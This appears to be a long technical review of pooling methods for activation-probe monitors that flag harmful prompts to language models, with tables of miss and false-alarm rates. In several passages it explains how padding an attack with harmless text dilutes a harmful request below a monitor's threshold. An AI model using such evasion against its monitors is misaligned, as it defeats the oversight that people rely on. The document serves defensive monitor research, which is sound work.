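If the highest token score in harmless texts rises predictably with length, an operator could raise the threshold to match. The simplest way is to collect harmless texts in several length ranges and set the threshold for each range so that 1% of its texts exceed it.

This can work only if the maximum still separates harmful from harmless texts of the same length. There is some evidence that it does on moderately long texts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trained detectors for false statements in model answers and used AUROC to measure how well they ranked the answers, which doesn't depend on a threshold. On one model, the maximum's AUROC was 8.1 points higher than the mean's at a limit of 256 tokens and 12.1 points higher at 1,024.

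The price of a higher threshold is more misses. In the example with normally distributed scores, suppose that the harmful passage has 50 tokens, whose scores also have a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the threshold that keeps false alarms at 1% and the share of attacks missed, for a passage with an average score of 6 and for a weaker one with an average of 4:

| Length (tokens) | Threshold | Missed, average score 6 | Missed, average score 4 |
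|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.8 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 7.5 | under 0.1% | 13% |
| 900,000 | 9.2 | 6% | 79% |

A threshold that rises with input length still catches clear attacks but misses those with weaker signals. An attacker who knows about the rule can add harmless text until the threshold exceeds the attack's score. Padding would then defeat the maximum much as it defeats the mean, though it would take far more text.

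No published study of harm probes appears to have tested a threshold that rises with length. The closest evidence comes from the two error weightings that Kramár and colleagues tried. Giving misses a weight of 1 instead of 5 favours higher thresholds, with these results on long prompts:

| Probe | False alarms, weight 5 | False alarms, weight 1 | Missed, weight 5 | Missed, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
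| MultiMax, trained with attention weights | 43.97% | 3.82% | 0% | 2.16% |
| MultiMax, trained with maximum | 7.76% | 3.33% | 0.4% | 3.90% |
| MultiMax, trained with maximum, 20 heads | 82.14% | 23.40% | 0% | 0.87% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 1.72% | 0.25% | 4.76% | 30.30% |

For the attention-trained version, the higher threshold removed more than nine-tenths of the false alarms and missed about 5 more of the 231 attacks, but it also raised the miss rate on short attacks from 8.35% to 24.13%. An operator would therefore want the lower threshold for short inputs and the higher one for long inputs, which a length-dependent threshold provides. The trade was much worse for the AlphaEvolve probe, where the higher threshold avoided 12 false alarms among 812 prompts but missed another 59 attacks.

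The new weighting could again have changed the selected copy of the probe as well as the threshold. It must have changed the copy in at least one case, because a 20-head probe trained on windows and pooled by MultiMax went from 6.53% false alarms on long prompts to 19.33%, and a higher threshold on the same copy cannot increase false alarms.

Some related work sets thresholds using whole texts, which accounts for length indirectly. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, built monitors that warn when a model's answer is about to get stuck in a loop. They chose the lowest threshold at which no more than a fixed share of normal answers raised an alarm at any token. This controls false alarms for the mix of lengths in the validation data, which stopped at 4,096 tokens, but the same threshold would be too low for much longer answers.

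*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) sets separate thresholds for different lengths, but for detectors of AI-written text that average their scores. Averages vary less as texts grow, so the correction is the opposite of the one a maximum needs. For one detector, a threshold calculated from a normal distribution to give 5% false alarms gave only 1.1% to 3.2%, so the study set its thresholds from the ranking of observed scores instead. A normal distribution would be even less reliable for a maximum over 900,000 tokens, because the threshold would depend on much rarer scores.

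A direct test for harm probes would need no new training. Kramár and colleagues list 202 long harmless prompts and 429 long attacks as validation data, although they didn't use them to choose the thresholds in their main comparison. Setting a separate threshold that only two of the 202 harmless prompts exceed would give a false-alarm rate of about 1% on those prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.5%, but even 3.5% would be a large improvement on 43.97%.

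## Do learned attention weights solve the problem?

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. In principle, it can avoid both kinds of failure by giving almost no weight to harmless code or to a stray high score. However, in tests by Kramár and colleagues, an attention probe trained on short texts missed most attacks in very long prompts. The same design worked well after training on long prompts, but that training took far more compute.

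### How the probe computes its weights

Each head of an attention probe holds two learned lists of numbers, a query vector q and a value vector v. Multiplying a token's transformed activation y by v gives the per-token score, as in other probes. Multiplying it by q gives a second number, the attention score, which affects only how much the token counts. The softmax function turns attention scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each attention score and divides each result by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The probe's score is the sum over its heads:

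f = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ) (vₕ · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ) ]

The six tokens in the earlier example have scores of −2, −1, 5, 3, −2 and −3. If one head gives them attention scores of 0, 0, 3, 2, 0 and 0, the third token gets 64% of the weight, the fourth gets 23%, and the others get about 3% each. The pooled score is then 3.64, compared with 0 for the mean and 5 for the maximum.

Bajwa and Poesio do the steps in a different order. They average the activations with the learned weights and then score the average, which gives the same number because the scoring step is linear. Like McKenzie and colleagues, they train three copies of the probe and average their scores.

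*Attention probes*, a 2025 post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a design that also gives each head a position weight. This could be risky on long inputs. If the probe multiplies the weight by the token's position, a weight that adds 1 to the attention score over 10,000 tokens would add 90 over 900,000, and almost all the attention would go to one end of the text. The formula Kramár and colleagues use has no position term.

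The softmax probe, which McKenzie and colleagues introduced, is simpler. It has no query vector and uses the per-token score z itself to set the weights:

f = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T) zⱼ / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is a number called the temperature, which the developer chooses. A very high temperature makes all the weights nearly equal, so the result is close to the mean. A temperature near zero gives almost all the weight to the highest score, so the result is close to the maximum. For the six tokens:

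| Temperature | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 4.74 |
| 0.1 | 5.00 |

McKenzie and colleagues set the temperature to 5. In a softmax probe, a token with a high score always gets a high weight. An attention probe can score and weight a token separately, as it did when it gave "jammer" a high score but little weight.

### How much weight does a short passage get?

Suppose that a harmful passage of k tokens sits in a text of n tokens, and that each token in the passage has an attention score Δ higher than every other token. Each harmful token then counts e^Δ times as much as a harmless one, so the passage's share of the total weight is

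k·e^Δ / [k·e^Δ + (n − k)] = 1 / [1 + ((n − k)/k)·e^(−Δ)]

For a passage of 50 tokens and a gap of 5, each harmful token counts about 148 times as much as a harmless one. The last column uses the same per-token scores as the example on averaging, 6 for harmful tokens and −2 for harmless ones:

| Length of text (tokens) | Share of tokens | Share of weight | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | 98% | 5.84 |
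| 1,000 | 5% | 89% | 5.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 43% | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 7% | −1.45 |
| 900,000 | 0.006% | 0.8% | −1.93 |

These numbers are illustrative because Kramár and colleagues don't publish their probes' attention scores. With a threshold of 0, this probe would flag the passage in texts of up to about 22,000 tokens, whereas the mean fails at 200. If the gap is fixed, attention weights greatly delay dilution as texts get longer but can't prevent it.

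The gap that gives the passage half of the weight is

Δ = ln((n − k)/k)

The required gap is 1.1 for 200 tokens and 9.8 for 900,000, rising by about 2.3 with every tenfold increase in length. This is modest compared with mean pooling, which would require harmful tokens to score about 36,000 each. An attention probe could therefore handle a million tokens if it learned a large enough gap.

Training on short texts does little to widen the gap. In a 200-token text, widening it from 5 to 9.8 raises the passage's share of the weight from 98% to 99.98% and the pooled score from 5.84 to 6.00. The probe already classifies the text correctly with near certainty, so the training error barely changes. Kramár and colleagues also trained with weight decay, which mildly penalizes large parameters and so works against very large gaps. Even in an attack of just under 10,000 tokens, the upper limit in their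 short data, a 50-token passage would need a gap of only about 5.3 to get half the weight.

Real harmless tokens also vary in their attention scores, which makes the task harder. The exponential amplifies high scores, so a few harmless tokens with unusually high scores gain much more weight than the rest lose. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the harmless text as a whole has e^(σ²/2) times as much weight as it would without variation. For σ = 2, the gap needed at 900,000 tokens rises from 9.8 to 11.8.

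It might seem that an operator could fix this by multiplying all attention scores by some factor c on long inputs. That widens the gap to cΔ, but it also increases the spread of the harmless scores. The passage's net advantage is

cΔ − c²σ²/2

With a gap of Δ = 5 and σ = 2, doubling the attention scores lowers the passage's net advantage from 3 to 2. The best scaling factor is Δ/σ², which gives a net advantage of Δ²/(2σ²). For that to reach 9.8, the passage's attention scores must be about 4.4 standard deviations above those of ordinary tokens. If the query vector doesn't separate harmful tokens from harmless ones that well, no rescaling can make up for it. Max pooling has a similar problem, since the highest of 900,000 harmless scores is typically 4.8 standard deviations above average.

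### What happened on near-maximal prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested an attention probe on the same data as the mean probe and MultiMax, and they also trained one version with long prompts:

| Test set | Type of error | Trained on short texts | Trained with long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | missed | 9.98% | 9.40% |
| Long attacks | missed | 87.88% | 1.34% |
| Short ordinary prompts | false alarms | 0.3% | 0.6% |
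| Long ordinary prompts | false alarms | 0% | 1.17% |
| Multi-turn attacks | missed | 35.91% | 29.34% |
| Known jailbreaks | missed | 2.40% | 3.33% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | missed | 43.39% | 35.50% |

The attention probe trained on short texts caught about nine in ten short attacks but only about one in eight long ones. It missed 87.88% of the long attacks, which matches 203 of 231, so it caught 28, compared with 2 for the mean probe. Learned weights helped, but far too little to make the probe useful at this length. With misses weighted 1 instead of 5, the probe missed 92.21% of the long attacks.

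The cause seems to be the weights, not the per-token scores. The MultiMax version trained with attention weights flagged all 231 long attacks. Given its false-alarm rate of 43.97% on long ordinary prompts, stray tokens in the code might account for about 102 of those detections, but not easily for the other 129. In those 129 prompts, the harmful request probably still had high token scores, and the attention average diluted them with scores from the code. The comparison isn't exact, because each pooling rule had its own threshold and may have used a different one of the 100 trained copies.

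### Too many alarms or too few?

The paper's description of this problem doesn't match its results. When Kramár and colleagues introduce MultiMax, they write that softmax weighting "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts" and refer the reader to their main results. They use "overtriggering" to mean false alarms on ordinary harmless texts. But in those results the attention probe missed most of the attacks and raised no false alarms on long ordinary prompts under either error metric. They also say there that taking the maximum prevents dilution, which fits the results much better. Two versions of the paper contain both the overtriggering claim and these results, so this doesn't look like a slip in a single draft.

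They may have had in mind the attention-trained probe with the maximum as its final rule, which did raise many false alarms. But that would be a strange reason to propose MultiMax, because the false alarms appeared only after the maximum replaced the softmax.

Another possibility is that some attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs, but the selected copy didn't. When a prompt is long enough, the request hardly affects the pooled score, which settles near a value that depends on the surrounding code. The probe flags nearly everything if this value is above the threshold, and misses nearly every attack but raises almost no false alarms if it is below.

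The value can be higher than the average score of the code. Suppose that attention scores and token scores both vary with a standard deviation of 2 and have a correlation of 0.5, so that tokens with higher attention tend to have higher scores. If both follow a normal distribution, the weighted average in a very long harmless text is

b + 0.5 × 2 × 2 = b + 2

where b is the plain average. For b = −2, the pooled score settles at 0. A short text contains few of the rare tokens with very high attention, so its score is usually lower. This means that the pooled score of harmless text can rise with length, as it does with the maximum, but it levels off. A probe with a stronger correlation would settle higher and could flag harmless long prompts as a matter of course.

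The 100 copies of the attention probe differed considerably. The median copy had a weighted test error of 0.038, the selected one 0.035 and the best one 0.018. Kramár and colleagues don't break these errors down by test set, so it isn't known whether some copies raised many false alarms on long prompts, or whether the best copy handled long attacks well. Until that breakdown is available, the published error rates, which show a probe that doesn't flag long inputs, are better evidence than the sentence about overtriggering.

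### Training on long inputs

When the attention probe was trained with long prompts, its miss rate on long attacks fell from 87.88% to 1.34%. Its false-alarm rate on long ordinary prompts rose from zero to 1.17%, and its results on short texts hardly changed. Its weighted test error, 2.38%, was the lowest of all the probes in the main comparison. Kramár and colleagues conclude that the design has enough capacity for long inputs. A query vector can evidently separate harmful requests from code well enough, but training on short texts doesn't produce one that does.

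Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short texts, mainly because of memory. A training program has to keep the activations of every token available, and one prompt can have a million tokens. The width of Gemini's activations isn't public, but with 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would take up about 7.4 gigabytes at a single layer. A thousand such prompts would take up 7.4 terabytes. If the short training texts averaged 500 tokens, all 3,175 together would need only about 13 gigabytes.

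For short texts, Kramár and colleagues could therefore load all the activations once and use the full training set for every update of the probe's weights. The long activations did not fit in the fast memory of their TPUs (Google's chips for machine learning), even on large clusters. Training had to go through these steps instead:

1. The program splits the long and short examples into loading batches and moves them between the host computer's memory and the chips in every pass through the data.
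2. It takes examples from each training dataset in turn, so that the mix of data doesn't drift within a pass.
3. It divides each loading batch into smaller training batches and updates the probe after each one.

They also had to write their own data-loading software, which used the chips about five times more efficiently. The test data for long prompts didn't fit on one TPU node, so they spread the testing over many ordinary processors, each loading a random part of the data.

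Only training requires the extra compute. Once trained, the probe does the same arithmetic per token as one trained on short texts. A company that needs a single probe for a large service might well accept a 22-fold increase, since training a probe takes little compute to begin with. The increase matters more when researchers train 100 copies of every design or use AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 designs, and Kramár and colleagues wanted to keep training compute low for this kind of work.

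The 1.34% figure needs some caution because it may come from a different test set. According to the paper's list of author contributions, one author ran all the final probe evaluations except those of the probe trained on long inputs. No whole number out of 231 attacks gives 1.34%, and no whole number out of 812 harmless prompts gives 1.17%. However, 23 out of 1,718 does give 1.34%, and 1,718 is the number of long test attacks in the paper's table of sample sizes. A set of that size would produce such a match by chance about one time in six, so this could be a coincidence.

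If the probe did face all 1,718 attacks, its result may be too favourable. A set that large must include attacks whose requests also appeared in the short training data, so the probe could have seen many of the test requests during training, without the surrounding code. The paper's table of training data also lists no long prompts, so it is unclear how many this probe was trained on or how similar they were to the test prompts. These problems probably don't explain a drop in the miss rate from 87.88% to 1.34%, because the probe trained on short texts did badly even though its miss rate comes from the smaller set. But a difference of one or two points between this probe and the best designs trained on short texts means very little.

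### Running the probe during generation

The attention formula seems to require going back over the whole text whenever a new token arrives, because every weight depends on the sum over all tokens. Kramár and colleagues show that this isn't necessary. For each head, the probe only has to store the current weighted average A and the sum Z of the exponentials so far. When a new token arrives with attention score s and per-token score v, the update is

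Z_new = Z + e^s

β = e^s / Z_new

A_new = A + β(v − A)

Here β is the new token's share of the total weight. All earlier weights shrink by the same factor, 1 − β, so the probe can update the running average without reprocessing earlier tokens. For the six-token example, the update gives running averages of −2, −1.5, 4.41, 4.06, 3.86 and 3.64, and the last matches the full formula's score.

In practice, the probe stores the logarithm of Z, because the exponentials can become too large for a computer to represent. A probe with ten heads keeps 20 numbers in memory, whether it has processed a hundred tokens or a million, and the total computation grows linearly with the length of the text. This shortcut works because the probe's query vectors are fixed after training. An ordinary language model can't use it, because each new token has its own query, which the model compares with all the earlier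 tokens. The shortcut also fails for a probe with several layers of attention pooling.

Under this update, a long stretch of harmless text can dilute later scores. After 900,000 harmless tokens with an attention score of 0, Z is 900,000. A new token with an attention score of 5 then gets a weight of only 0.016%, so even a very high per-token score hardly moves the average. The same token would get 99% of the weight if it were second in the text. A streaming monitor with this rule therefore becomes less sensitive as the text gets longer. This is a serious weakness when an answer turns harmful late, unless the probe has learned very large gaps in attention score. Kramár and colleagues presented the update as a method but did not test the probe on answers in progress.

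### Results when training and test texts are alike

Attention probes look much better on public datasets. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies of each design on each of 12 classification tasks, including questions about truthfulness, moral judgements and news topics, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. Unlike in the cyberattack tests, the training and test texts came from the same source, so their lengths were similar.

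The paper's table of median AUROC for individual datasets puts the plain attention probe narrowly first. The last column gives the median across the datasets it lists:

| Probe | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention, ten heads | 0.983 |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 0.983 |
| MultiMax, ten heads | 0.979 |
| Attention within windows, ten heads | 0.979 |
| Linear classifier from earlier work | 0.951 |

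The paper's text gives slightly lower figures than the table, with 0.975 for both attention and AlphaEvolve, possibly because the table covers only nine of the 12 datasets. The order is much the same in both. The attention probe also varied least between copies. Choosing the best copy instead of the median improved its AUROC by only 0.007 on average.

The largest gain over earlier published results was on a dataset of everyday moral judgements, where the attention probe reached 0.94 and an earlier probe 0.86. Kramár and colleagues think this gain may come from the small neural network that transforms the activations, so it may not be due to the attention weights. The attention probe's lead over MultiMax is also tiny. The tests do show that attention pooling has no general defect that would explain its failure on long prompts. But they don't isolate the effect of length, because the training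 and test texts also matched in topic and style. AUROC also doesn't measure whether a threshold chosen on one kind of text works on another.

Other studies suggest that learned weights can perform poorly when the data changes. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) compares two probes for detecting false statements in model answers, one that pools over tokens with attention and one that applies attention across a model's layers. The token-pooling probe did slightly better on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data. It used only the last 20 tokens of each text, so dilution over a long input did not cause the worse result.

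A small experiment in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) found a different weakness in softmax weights, which often made probes focus on a single token when classifying short stories. Weights without the exponential did best by far, and a plain average did poorly. Relying on one token is a problem for much the same reason as taking the maximum. On a long input, a harmless token may get the most attention. The probe then raises a false alarm if that token's score is high, and can miss an attack elsewhere in the text if it is low.

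The least favourable result comes from *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), which covers six language models and two datasets of answers with safety labels. Its probes describe each token by its angular distance from 600 reference activations, instead of using the token's activations directly, so that a probe can move from one model to another. A single-head attention probe did consistently worse than a linear probe with mean pooling, both on the model it was trained on and other models. Balancing the two classes and using stronger weight decay reduced the gap on long answers but didn't close it. Dilution alone can't explain this, because it affects mean pooling even more. The attention probe must have learned weights that were worse than equal ones, at least for this unusual kind of input.

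## Do sliding windows and moving averages fix both errors?

The mean fails on long inputs because it averages too many tokens, and the maximum fails because it depends on only one. A sliding window is a compromise. The probe averages the scores of a fixed number of consecutive tokens, repeats this at every position in the text, and keeps the highest average:

f = maxₜ (1/w) Σⱼ zⱼ

Here w is the window width, and the sum covers the w tokens ending at position t. Averaging within the window reduces the effect of a single stray score. Because the last step takes the maximum, text outside the window can't dilute the score of a harmful passage, however long that text is.

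Text classifiers used this idea long before activation probes did. Kramár and colleagues trace it to two papers on neural networks for language, *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* by Collobert and colleagues (2011) and Kim's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014). These networks slide a filter over a few neighbouring words at a time and keep its highest response anywhere in the text. The filter has a separate learned weight for each position in the window, while a rolling mean weights every position equally.

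McKenzie and colleagues applied the rule to activation probes with a 40-token window. On their short high-stakes conversations, the rule behaved much like the single-token maximum and did worse overall than the mean.

### How wide should the window be?

A harmful passage that is shorter than the window has to share it with harmless tokens. The dilution formula then applies with the window's width w in place of the text's length n:

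highest rolling mean = b + (k/w)(a − b)

If harmful tokens score 6 and harmless ones score −2, a window containing a three-token harmful passage averages 0.4 when it is 10 tokens wide and −0.5 when it is 16 tokens wide. At a threshold of 0, only the narrower window flags the passage. These averages are the same whether the text has 200 tokens or 900,000.

Wider windows have the advantage of suppressing random variation. The last column below uses the earlier assumption that harmless scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2. It shows roughly how high the best window of purely harmless text gets in an input of 900,000 tokens:

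| Window (tokens) | Passage of 3 | Passage of 10 | Passage of 50 | Highest harmless window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 16 | −0.5 | 3 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 40 | −1.4 | 0 | 6 | −0.5 |
| 100 | −1.8 | −1.2 | 2 | −1.0 |

A window of one token is the same as taking the maximum, and harmless text then scores higher than the attack. With a window of 10, a ten-token harmful passage scores far higher than anything in the harmless text, but the three-token passage's score of 0.4 is still below the harmless text's 1.0. A harmful passage needs at least four tokens to score above the harmless text with a window of 10, and at least eight with a window of 40. In this model the ideal window is exactly as long as the harmful passage, but nobody knows that length in advance.

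The highest rolling mean still rises as inputs grow, but more slowly than the highest single score. Between 200 and 900,000 tokens, the highest ten-token mean rises by about 1.3, while the highest single score rises by about 4.2. A threshold set on short texts is therefore less wrong on long ones if it is applied to the rolling mean.

Averaging helps less on real text than in this calculation. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so averaging ten of them removes less variation than averaging ten independent scores. If a technical term or a line of exploit-like code raises the scores of ten tokens in a row, averaging those ten scores does not reduce the increase.

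### A moving average with one stored number

An exponential moving average (EMA) smooths scores without a fixed window. At each token it mixes the new score with the previous average:

EMAⱼ = α·zⱼ + (1 − α)·EMAⱼ₋₁

The average starts at 0, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight of older tokens shrinks. With α = 0.5, the newest token has a weight of 0.5, the one before it 0.25, the next 0.125, and so on. For the six-token example (−2, −1, 5, 3, −2, −3), the averages are −1, −1, 2, 2.5, 0.25 and −1.38. The probe's final score is the highest average, 2.5.

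An EMA probe has to store only its current average, whereas a rolling mean over ten tokens has to store the last ten scores. Both also store the highest average so far. Since both use that maximum as the text's final score, a monitor that checks after every token flags exactly the same texts as one that waits for the end. An attention probe's running update has the same form as the EMA's, but the weight it gives a new token shrinks as the text grows. The EMA's weight stays at α, so a harmful passage after 900,000 tokens counts as much as one near the start.

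To compare an EMA with a window, suppose again that the scores vary independently. A mean over w tokens has 1/w of the variance of a single score, and an EMA that has been running for a while has α/(2 − α) of it. Setting the two equal gives

w = 2/α − 1

An α of 0.5 therefore smooths about as much as a window of three tokens, and an α of 0.1 about as much as a window of 19. He and colleagues use an α of 0.1 with their own probe and apply it to window averages instead of single-token scores.

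Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed the EMA probe as a remedy for dilution and chose α = 0.5 because it did best in preliminary experiments. They also trained language models of several sizes as classifiers and compared them with the probes on requests about biological weapons. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which needs about 0.6% of the computation of the largest. The EMA probe is trained the same way as the mean probe, but its performance fell between that of the classifiers needing 2% and 9% of the largest one's computation.

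### Why a span of three tokens smooths so little

Kramár and colleagues found that on near-maximal prompts, the linear probe with an EMA at α = 0.5 missed 4 of 231 attacks (1.73%), while the mean probe missed 229. But the EMA probe raised false alarms on 13.55% of the long ordinary prompts, compared with 0.5% for the mean probe. The EMA probe also flagged 75.41% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so the problem isn't confined to long inputs.

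The table shows why a larger α makes false alarms more likely. It gives the peak of the average when the surrounding text scores −2:

| α | Approximate span | 3 harmful tokens at 6 | 50 harmful tokens at 6 | 1 stray token at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 99 | −1.5 | 3.1 | −1.6 |

At α = 0.5, one stray token outscores a fifty-token harmful passage. At 0.2 or 0.1, the long passage scores well above the stray token. But no value of α makes the three-token passage score clearly higher than the stray token. At 0.5 the stray token scores much higher, and at 0.1 or less the two are almost level because their total scores are nearly equal. Extreme single scores are a particular risk for a probe trained on averages. Kramár and colleagues tried only α = 0.5, so it is unknown how much a smaller value would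 have helped on their long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues may also have tested a weaker rule than the one proposed by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who apply the sigmoid before smoothing. The sigmoid caps the stray token at 1, so it can raise the average only from 0.12 to 0.56, while three harmful tokens raise it to 0.89. Without the sigmoid, as in Kramár and colleagues' formula, the stray token raises the average to 9 and the three harmful tokens raise it only to 5. The cap also makes a score of 6 nearly indistinguishable from a score of 20, but some of the 13.55% may still come from leaving out the sigmoid.

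### How the rolling attention probe works

Kramár and colleagues combined a sliding window with learned attention weights. They call the result the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe. By default it has ten heads and a window of ten tokens, and it works like this:

1. A small neural network transforms the activation of each token.
2. Each head computes two numbers from the result, a per-token score and an attention score.
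3. At every position, the head takes the last ten tokens and turns their attention scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. The head uses these weights to average the ten per-token scores.
5. The probe takes the maximum of these averages over all positions.

The paper writes out the last step for a single head, but in its general scheme each head pools separately and the probe sums the results. This suggests that each head can pick a different window.

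The weights make it easier to choose a width. Suppose the three harmful tokens in the earlier example have attention scores 5 higher than those of the seven harmless tokens in their window. They then get 98% of the weight, and the window scores 5.9 instead of 0.4. The three tokens share the weight with only seven others, whereas in an ordinary attention probe they would share it with all the other tokens in the prompt.

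The weights can also undo the smoothing. A stray token with a score of 20 gives a window average of 0.2 if its attention score is ordinary, but 18.7 if its attention score is 5 higher than its neighbours'. This kind of false alarm requires both scores to be high, which training discourages because the probe learns with the same windows and a harmless text with such a token would count as an error.

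### What happened on near-maximal prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained the rolling attention probe only on short texts, then tried two rules for the final decision. Rolling pooling keeps the windows, while MultiMax drops both the windows and the weights, and takes each head's highest single-token score.

| Probe | Final pooling | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | False alarms, short ordinary prompts |
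|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention, 10 heads | rolling | 3.03% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Rolling attention, 10 heads | MultiMax | 1.73% | 1.85% | 0.5% |
| Rolling attention, 20 heads | rolling | 5.19% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Rolling attention, 20 heads | MultiMax | 0% | 6.53% | 0.4% |
| Linear | EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% | 1.01% |

Both ten-head versions keep both errors low on long prompts, unlike the mean, the plain maximum and the attention probe trained on short prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier on the same prompts, missed 6.06% of the long attacks and falsely flagged 0.7% of the long ordinary prompts. The attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well as the rolling probes, but cost 22 times as much to train.

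The choice between the two pooling rules depends on very few prompts. Rolling pooling missed 7 of 231 attacks, and MultiMax pooling missed 4. Rolling pooling raised 10 false alarms on 812 prompts, and MultiMax raised 15.

Doubling the number of heads makes the difference clearer. False alarms on long prompts stayed at about 1% with rolling pooling but rose from 1.85% to 6.53% with MultiMax pooling. We would expect this if each head's highest single score rises with length much faster than its highest window average.

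The gap between short and long false alarms fits the same explanation. For the ten-head probe with rolling pooling, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.7% on short prompts to 1.23% on long ones, as the false-alarm formula predicts if long prompts have about 1.8 times as many independent chances of error. The factor is about 4 with MultiMax pooling, 14 for the EMA probe, and 31 for the attention-trained probe that used a plain maximum. These factors are rough because the short-prompt rates are small and rounded, but they are smaller for probes that smooth their scores more, either during training or at the final decision.

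Smoothing also made training more predictable. The median copy of the ten-head probe with rolling pooling had a weighted test error of 0.027, compared with 0.026 for the selected copy and 0.022 for the best. The median copy of MultiMax trained with the maximum had an error of 0.076, far above its best copy. Rolling pooling is therefore much less risky for a developer who trains only one copy.

Kramár and colleagues chose the version with rolling pooling for their further experiments. Its weighted error was 2.64%, slightly higher than the 2.50% with MultiMax pooling, but the MultiMax figure had far larger error bars.

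### Are the differences larger than chance?

Training the same design again can give a noticeably different probe, so the result of comparing one selected copy of each design could be due to luck. Kramár and colleagues therefore estimated how often one design would beat another on the test data if they trained 100 copies of each and kept the copy with the lowest validation error. To avoid training thousands of new probes, they used a bootstrap, which draws new sets of 100 at random from the copies they already had.

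| Design | Beats linear, mean | Beats linear, EMA | Beats attention | Beats MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention, rolling pooling | 1.0 | 1.0 | over 0.996 | over 0.999 |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax pooling | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.91 | over 0.99 |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 1.0 | 1.0 | over 0.96 | over 0.99 |

Both rolling versions beat the linear probes in nearly every resample. The paper calls all the improvements in the table statistically significant, but the MultiMax version beat the attention probe in only 91% of resamples, below the usual standard of 95%.

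The results don't show which of the top designs is best. Rolling pooling beat AlphaEvolve's design in 51% of resamples and MultiMax pooling in 48%, about what chance would give. A developer could reasonably choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity or how much the results vary between copies.

This bootstrap measures only random variation in training. Every resample uses the same test prompts, so a frequency of 1.0 doesn't mean the result would hold for a different set of attacks. The bootstrap also compares weighted error over all the test sets, including jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations, so two designs with equal overall error could still differ on long inputs.

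### How the error weights change the ranking

The weighted error depends on how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight of misses from 1 to 5, against 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, because the earlier weights led to extremely high miss rates. Their appendix gives the earlier results.

For the ten-head probe with rolling pooling, the earlier weights raised the share of long attacks it missed from 3.03% to 9.96% and lowered false alarms on long prompts from 1.23% to 0.37%. That is 16 more missed attacks and 7 fewer false alarms. With MultiMax pooling, misses rose to 4.76% and false alarms fell to 0.49%. The EMA probe also missed 4.76%, but it still gave false alarms on 4.19% of long prompts, so neither weighting makes it competitive with the rolling attention probe.

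The ranking changed too. Weighted errors in the two right-hand columns are comparable only within a column:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed, weight 5 | Long attacks missed, weight 1 | Weighted error, weight 5 | Weighted error, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention, rolling pooling | 3.03% | 9.96% | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax pooling | 1.73% | 4.76% | 2.50% | 0.95% |
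| AlphaEvolve, final design | 4.76% | 30.30% | 2.53% | 0.96% |
| Plain attention | 87.88% | 92.21% | 3.53% | 0.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 6.06% | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 13.42% | 2.21% | 0.94% |

Under the earlier weights, the plain attention probe scores slightly better than the rolling probe with MultiMax pooling, although it missed 92.21% of the long attacks. Its false-alarm rates were low enough to offset those misses in the weighted error. A developer who looked only at the weighted error could have deployed a probe that almost anyone could evade with enough padding.

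The two Gemini models have no threshold to adjust, so their decisions are the same in both columns, yet Flash goes from first place in the table to last. In the main results, the rolling probe with MultiMax pooling has an error of 2.50%, higher than Flash's 2.04% and Pro's 2.21%, although the paper claims it outperforms all the language models. That claim may be left over from the earlier version of the metric, because rolling pooling does beat both models under the earlier weights. MultiMax pooling, however, still does slightly worse than Pro under those weights.

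### False alarms on harmless text about dangerous subjects

A window protects against isolated spikes, but a harmless discussion of a dangerous subject can raise many neighbouring scores at once. He et al. tested the rolling attention design on biology conversations and found a large difference between two test sets. They measured the share of harmful exchanges a probe catches, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. Random guessing would score about 2%.

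When the harmless examples were ordinary chatbot conversations, the rolling attention probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.41%. On a set where the harmless conversations were also about biology, it scored 19.58%, while a softmax probe scored 53.53% and He and colleagues' own method scored 68.29%. Their method averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so a single window can't determine the result. They attribute the weakness of other streaming probes to rules that let a few high-scoring tokens dominate.

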